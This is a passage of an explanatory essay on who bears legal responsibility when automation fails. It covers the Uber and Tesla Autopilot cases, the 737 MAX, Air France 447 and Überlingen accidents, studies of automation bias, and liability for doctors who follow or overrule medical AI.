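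Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed the case against Uber because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she did not explain why.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to the company. Federal law would have kept the NTSB's report, the fullest public account of Uber's mistakes, out of a civil trial for damages. The agency investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault.

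Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the two sides still disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone beside her.

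Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was inevitable once the company put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Both arguments have merit. Vasquez took the legal blame for a system she had not designed, as people do in a moral crumple zone. But she had more control than that term suggests, since she could have looked up and braked, although she had no power to restore a second operator or Volvo's emergency braking.

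### The Autopilot prosecution in California

In 2022, California prosecutors also charged the driver of a Tesla with vehicular manslaughter. The car was on Autopilot in December 2019 when it ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver still had to watch the road. Newsday described the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a motorist for a crash involving a partly automated driving system.

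That driver was a customer, whereas Vasquez was a trained employee paid to supervise the car. Her duty to watch was therefore clearer, but her employer also had more power over how she worked. Uber chose the route, the crew and the safety equipment, and could have checked her recordings at any time. A Tesla owner chooses when and where to switch on Autopilot, within the limits Tesla builds into it. The main question in a civil case in Florida was whether those limits were too loose.

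### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

Her family and Angulo settled with McGee separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three defects that their experts alleged:

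- Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could switch it on anywhere with lane markings.
- Autopilot shut off if a driver's hands were off the wheel for too long, but the driver could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- The system did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about the dangers of relying on Autopilot. Their claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation failed before trial.

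In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide the design and warning claims. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that although McGee had admitted driving unsafely, this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the warning claim proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find information about the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

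Tesla's strongest argument, in its motion against the verdict, was that McGee was overriding the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator (Tesla, 2025). Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have braked for a vehicle parked outside its lane. If both points are right, it is hard to see how the third alleged defect caused the crash, since the plaintiffs expected the car to brake in those circumstances.

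The argument works less well against the other two defects. If Autopilot had refused to run on that road, McGee might have kept looking ahead because he knew nothing else was steering, or he might have reached for the phone anyway, as drivers did before Autopilot. Tesla called the experts' opinion on this question speculative. But McGee's testimony about what he expected gave the jury some evidence that he had relied on the system.

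In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides into $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

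Tesla had to pay only its own share of the $129 million in compensation. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought the whole amount from Tesla, less whatever McGee had paid them. More than four-fifths of the judgment against Tesla is punitive damages, so its size is a poor measure of how much of the crash the jury blamed on the company.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

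In its motion, Tesla made several fallback arguments on damages. The table shows roughly what the company would owe if the appeals court accepted each one.

| Result | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million |
| Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes | $170 million |
| The US Constitution caps them at the amount of that compensation | $85 million |
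| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| No punitive damages, and lower compensation | $23 million |
| Tesla is not liable, because the car had no defect or McGee alone caused the crash | Nothing |

The fourth result is a real possibility. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla says the evidence there was materially identical. The Eleventh Circuit might accept that argument even though Judge Bloom did not. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, so losing on liability but avoiding punitive damages would still cost it less than settling.

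Tesla's supporters worry more about the finding of liability than about the amount of damages. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019. Florida law does judge a product by the technology available when it was made. But it is not obvious that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have required new technology, and a feature can be technically possible without being standard. The appeals court may have to decide how much weight to give industry custom when the product is new.

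### When the braking itself does the harm

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* alleged that the car did not brake when it should have. The opposite complaint is that a car brakes when it should not. The Chamber argues in its brief that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane would also brake more often for "phantom threats" and might cause the car behind to hit it. It cites a 2019 newspaper report on drivers' complaints about automatic braking, which shows that the problem exists but not that the plaintiffs' proposed design would have made it worse.

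Uber delayed its emergency braking to avoid needless stops. When it removed the delay after the Tempe crash, it reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25, if any, followed unnecessary braking, and some may have been caused by tailgating.

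The Chamber's brief sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design, and someone hurt in this way could use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That favours the claimant, because ordinary consumers don't expect a car to stop suddenly on an empty road. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Here the maker has a good reply, because a car designed to brake less often may hit more pedestrians.

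The second test would be the harder one for the cyclist who ran into the delivery robot when it stopped for a plastic bag. The cyclist would need to show that firm B could have made its overseer ignore the bag without also making it miss more children. That would take test data on both kinds of error, most of which firm B would hold. Firm B would also probably argue that the cyclist was following too closely. It couldn't argue that against the family of a pedestrian whom the overseer missed, so a court could treat misses more harshly than harmful interventions even if they did equal damage.

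### Does the law blame the nearest person?

Two prosecutions and one civil verdict, which is under appeal, are too few to show whether blame usually falls on the human driver. Prosecutors charged the driver in both the Uber case and the California Tesla case. Vasquez, the Uber driver, was convicted, and Uber was not charged. In *Benavides*, the civil case, the jury made the manufacturer share the blame.

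The difference may also reflect the type of case more than a change in attitudes. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty, and convicting a driver does not clear the company. The jury in *Benavides* had to divide the fault into percentages, and it still gave the driver twice as much as Tesla. Tesla was cleared in an earlier civil trial, in 2023, over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking and that *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car. Jurors may have more sympathy for a bystander than for someone who chose to use the system.

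Settlements make the pattern harder to see. Uber paid Herzberg's family and McGee paid the *Benavides* plaintiffs, but neither payment came with a public finding of fault. If makers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, the verdicts will understate their responsibility. Verdicts could also overstate it if a company fights only the claims it considers weak and then loses one badly.

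## What do aviation accidents show about automation that overrides pilots or hands back control?

Aviation has a longer record of shared control than self-driving cars, and its investigators publish details that a court settlement would keep private. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system acted on a false reading and kept overriding the pilots. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly with unreliable instruments. Above Überlingen in southern Germany, a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave one crew opposite orders. None of these systems learned from experience, so the accidents are evidence about overseers and handovers rather than training.

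### The system that kept overriding the crew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to make it fly like earlier 737s, partly so that pilots would not need new simulator training. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large in manual flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

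On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in under seven minutes. The captain could counter it with a trim switch, but using the switch also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. For several minutes the captain kept the trim close to 5 units or above, then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts:

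| Time (UTC) | Input | Trim afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down for 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, nose up for 5 seconds in two bursts | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
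| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The aircraft hit the sea seconds later, killing all 189 people on board.

The Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting electric power to the stabiliser. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had done so and landed safely, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and did not mention the cut-off in its fault report. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, so the crew on the accident flight had to diagnose a system they had never heard of while other alarms were sounding.

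Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to do the more detailed analysis that might have exposed the system's reliance on one sensor. It assumed that pilots would start to correct the problem within three seconds, and its engineers judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. Its simulator tests covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors.

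A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had Boeing's new instructions and cut the power to the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew had contributed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The summary from the BEA, France's air accident investigator, also lists inappropriate crew actions. The NTSB (2022), unusually, published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out. Both explanations could be true. Flying slower might have saved the aircraft, and so would having MCAS read a second sensor, but only Boeing could have made that change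 before takeoff.

### What happened to Boeing

US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. Prosecutors did not charge the company with causing the 346 deaths. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out what followed. Boeing admitted responsibility and prosecutors agreed to defer the case, but in 2024 prosecutors concluded that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. In 2025 they signed a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution.

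Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He held that he had no power to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

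No criminal court has convicted Boeing over the crashes. In 2022, a jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot, the only individual to stand trial. In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability for compensation in 2021, so juries had to decide only the amounts in cases that did not settle.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. These changes let pilots override MCAS, which in the original design they could do only if they found the right switches.

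### The autopilot that handed back control

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the remaining 4 minutes and 23 seconds of the flight.

An Airbus normally has an overseer that limits the angle of attack, so a pilot who pulls back too far does not stall the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, the flight computers switched to a mode that lacks this protection. The two copilots had to take manual control at the same moment they lost the overseer. The captain was resting outside the cockpit and returned about a minute and a half later.

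The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. By design, the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to set it off.

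Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot said that they had lost the speeds. But neither copilot began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and no message on their screens named the problem. Neither had practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude. All 228 people on board died. The copilots were in a similar position to a robot policy trained with an overseer and then run without it.

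The crash also resulted partly from an assumption about pilots. Manufacturers and regulators classified lost airspeed as "major", as they did MCAS, because they expected crews to diagnose the fault quickly. The BEA concluded that this expectation had failed. After the crash, however, test pilots from the European regulator, EASA, tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the rating. That is some evidence in Airbus's favour, but the test pilots knew which failure to expect, so their results can't show how a surprised crew would react at night.

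### From dismissal to conviction

The French courts took 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeals chamber sent it to trial. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found imprudent errors but no certain causal link to the deaths, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

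The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not provide an early cockpit message explaining the failure.
- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure that would have helped the crew.
- It underestimated how serious the probe failures were.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about them.

Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not acted properly on reports from crews who had experienced the same problem in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. It held that each of the companies' faults had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way.

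French law makes this kind of conviction easier against a company than against an individual. When the contribution to a death was indirect, a company can be convicted for ordinary negligence, but an individual must have committed a more serious fault. A company that designs the handover is usually an indirect cause, so it can be held liable under this rule when it might not be under a law focused on the last mistake.

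Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, or less than €1,000 for each person who died. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. That court reviews points of law rather than hearing the evidence again, so the argument over causation matters more than another reconstruction of the flight. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) argues that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

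A second case makes the fine look less exceptional. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris court fined the airline Swiftair the same €225,000 for the 2014 crash of a flight from Ouagadougou to Algiers. Ice blocked engine pressure sensors, and the automatic throttle held the thrust too low. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain altitude until the aircraft stalled, and 116 people died.

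### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, orders pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning of approaching conflicts and disrupted the telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through. The German accident investigators' 2004 report gives this sequence:

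| Seconds before collision | Controller | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | |
| 36 | | Orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the order to the Tupolev to descend | |
| 22 | | Orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | | Orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren. One of the Tupolev's pilots had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered.

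The Tupolev crew's choice was wrong but understandable. Their manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. The investigators found that international rules, national rules and manufacturers' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb. About 100 people were injured.

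Courts held several parties responsible for the Überlingen collision. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. A German court held Germany liable in 2006 because it had not validly delegated control of its airspace to the Swiss company, although Germany appealed. Spanish courts ordered Honeywell and ACSS, which made the collision-avoidance equipment, to compensate some of the families, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015. The controller never faced a court, and in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

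### Why the order of precedence matters

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made explicit that pilots must immediately follow an order from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The only exception is when following the order would endanger the aircraft, and even then pilots must never manoeuvre against it. Warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over TCAS orders, because climbing away from another aircraft doesn't help a crew whose own aircraft is about to stall.

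It makes sense to put TCAS first even if it is sometimes wrong. Its orders work by sending the two aircraft in opposite directions, and a crew that obeys someone else breaks that coordination. Pilots can also predict each other's actions only if both know which order takes priority. Engineers later improved the software so that it could reverse its orders more reliably if one aircraft moved the wrong way.

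Under ICAO's procedures, when a crew leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again once the crew reports that it is back on its cleared path, or accepts a new clearance, and the controller acknowledges this. Unlike a driver who regains control gradually over several seconds, the crew and controller therefore have an agreed point at which each duty starts and stops.

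Without a rule on whether TCAS or the controller takes priority, each party can blame the other after an accident. The controller can point out that TCAS ordered a climb, and the crew can point out that the controller ordered a descent. If the rule puts TCAS first, a crew that follows it into an accident has a strong defence, and attention moves to the people who designed TCAS or wrote the rule. A crew that disobeys TCAS has to explain why. Uber's and Volvo's braking systems on the car in Tempe had no such rule, which was one reason for switching Volvo's off.

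The same problem could arise if firm B's overseer stops the delivery robot on tram tracks and the remote supervisor tells it to drive on. If the overseer can always override the supervisor, firm C should not discipline the supervisor for the delay, and whoever chose that rule should be held responsible for leaving the robot in front of a tram. If the supervisor has the final say, firm C must make sure that the supervisor can see why the overseer stopped the robot, because the robot might have detected a child whom the camera feed does not show.

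Whether automation should outrank people depends on the machine. TCAS should outrank a controller because it has fresher information about the two aircraft and the controller's instructions arrive late. MCAS should not have outranked the pilots, because it relied on one sensor and could not check whether that sensor was wrong. Whoever decides which party has priority should be able to explain why that party is likely to have better information, and should tell everyone else about the decision. The pilots of Boeing's planes did not know that MCAS existed, or that it would keep acting after they corrected it.

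### When the aid is silent or wrong

Even a clear order of precedence depends on people noticing when something has failed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students tracked a target while monitoring gauges that were always correct. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave wrong advice on six other occasions.

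When the aid stayed silent, students who had it missed about 41% of the events, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Later studies found these errors of commission among doctors too.

As a rough illustration, suppose an overseer misses 5% of dangers and a person watching alone misses 3%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.15%. But if the person misses 41% of the dangers that the overseer misses, the pair misses about 2%. At that 41% rate, the pair does worse than the person alone once the overseer misses more than about 7% of dangers. This assumes that people act on every correct alarm, and students in a laboratory may behave differently from a trained crew. Still, a firm cannot measure the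 safety of the combined system by multiplying the two error rates.

Training does not remove the problem. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. In another experiment, students made fewer errors if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. So holding a supervisor accountable may help if the supervisor has the time and information to check.

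Both the automated overseer and the crew failed on Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed near Jakarta in January 2021 with 62 people on board. According to the Indonesian investigators, one thrust lever stuck, and the automatic throttle kept reducing power on the other engine. A monitor should have disconnected the throttle when the difference in thrust grew too large, but it acted late because it received a misleading reading from the wing surfaces. The pilots did not notice the uneven thrust or the growing turn in time, and the aircraft rolled out of control. The investigators suggested that the crew were inattentive because they trusted the automation too much. Their inattention does not excuse the monitor's failure, since the monitor was there to catch the fault if the pilots missed it.

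### Does aviation praise the machine and blame the pilot?

Elish and Hwang (2015) argue in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that aviation has credited automation with safer flying but still held pilots responsible when the automation fails. They trace this through the history of the autopilot, in which ideas about responsibility barely changed as machines took over more of the flying, and pilots were still expected to keep watch. In an early American case that fits their account, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a court held that the people in charge of an aircraft on autopilot still had to keep a constant lookout.

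More recent language can have the same effect. The Fifth Circuit's 2026 opinion attributes the MAX crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The phrase is accurate but omits that the pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it. Japanese courts convicted two controllers over the 2001 near-collision, although the rules on conflicting orders were unclear at the time.

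The larger accidents fit less easily with the idea that pilots take the blame. Courts convicted Airbus, Air France, Swiftair and managers at Skyguide, and Boeing and the makers of TCAS had to pay compensation. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the Air France ruling because it did not reduce the accident to an isolated human error. But the pilots in all these crashes had died, so prosecutors could only bring others to trial. A surviving crew might have faced charges alongside the companies, or instead of them.

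Elish and Hwang seem right about whom people blame first, but less right about whom courts eventually hold responsible. Court decisions can take a long time. The Air France families waited 17 years for a conviction that is still open to appeal, and the Boeing families never got a criminal trial of the company.

The convictions also had little to do with building inherently dangerous automation. Apart from the missing cockpit message, the faults the Paris court found concerned warnings, procedures, training and the response to earlier incidents. Skyguide's managers were convicted over how they staffed a control room at night. By the same reasoning, firm C could be liable for the tram passenger's broken wrist even if firm B's overseer worked as designed, because firm C gave one supervisor too many robots and no practice in taking over when two of them needed help.

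## Who answers when a doctor follows or overrules a medical AI?

A doctor reading a scan usually has more time than a pilot to check whether an automated system is right, so the law expects doctors to use their own judgement. According to *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the AI's developer.

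Medical AI can play either of the automated roles described earlier. A program that suggests a diagnosis or a dose resembles the learning agent, and the doctor supervises it. A program that flags a suspicious area on a scan is closer to an overseer, except that it checks a person's work and can often only warn. In both cases, the doctor can err by following the software when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right.

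### How wrong advice changes a diagnosis

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of diagnostic AI, describes an influential experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

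| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures may not carry over to a clinic. Real systems make mistakes much less often, which could lead doctors to trust them more, but real patients give doctors a reason to look harder.

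A smaller experiment found that experience gave better protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

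Doctors also seem to look less carefully when the software finds nothing. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

AI still improves breast screening overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload fell by 44%. But doctors who get used to AI may perform worse without it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only the three months before and after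 the introduction, and the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that when the AI fails, its doctors will perform as well as they did before they had it.

### Language models, sources and training

Language models can back up a wrong answer with fluent reasons and references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

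In 48 cases the doctor's own answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a source supportive because CORA had already convinced them. Even so, telling doctors to check the sources looks like weak protection, because these doctors did check and still gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's.

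In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not. That difference could be due to chance. One author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

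The 38.8% is relevant to lawsuits, however. Doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice, so a patient cannot prove that an AI misled a doctor merely by showing that the two agreed.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger than the group average. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not show whether training reduced the harm.

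Less experienced doctors may also benefit most from AI suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved a lot since then, so wrongly overruling one probably harms patients more now.

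### Why liability can discourage doctors from taking good advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses how American malpractice law would treat a doctor who follows or rejects an AI's advice, such as a recommended chemotherapy dose. The analysis assumes that courts protect doctors who give standard care, the treatment that competent doctors normally give.

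| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Good outcome, no liability | Harm, liability |
| Standard care | No | Harm, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Good outcome, no liability | Harm, no liability |
| Non-standard care | No | Harm, liability | Good outcome, no liability |

Liability arises in only two of the eight outcomes, those in which the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. A doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would therefore always give standard care, whatever the AI advised. MedTech Dive reports that Price and colleagues saw this as an incentive to use AI only to confirm decisions.

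This could be bad for patients. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors who reject the advice harm 80 patients and owe nothing, while those who follow it harm 20 and may have to compensate all 20.

Removing the threat of liability would create a different problem. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect that doctors protected from liability would rely on AI more, even when its advice seemed counterintuitive. The experiments above give reason for reservations about that greater reliance.

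### Has later law changed this?

English law leaves more room for disagreement than the table does. Under the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* cases, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation may therefore avoid liability if a responsible group of doctors would have done the same.

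In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), expects *Bolam* to remain central, but explains that failing to use AI could be negligent. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours. If using such a system became standard, the third row of the table would start to change, because a doctor who rejected its correct advice without a good reason might be liable.

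That is guidance, and according to NHS Resolution, no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for treatment that uses AI. But Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. HSJ (2026), a health-service journal, reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation.

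American law is also unsettled. MedTech Dive found little case law on medical AI in 2019, and seven years later Sánchez still describes the standard of care as in transition. Price and colleagues expected that AI might eventually become part of standard care, which would weaken doctors' incentive to ignore it.

An English hospital trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a software maker. If the software is defective, Clyde & Co expects the trust will probably still have to pay, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. But if a doctor reasonably relied on a wrong answer from the software, a negligence claim against the doctor may fail, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead.

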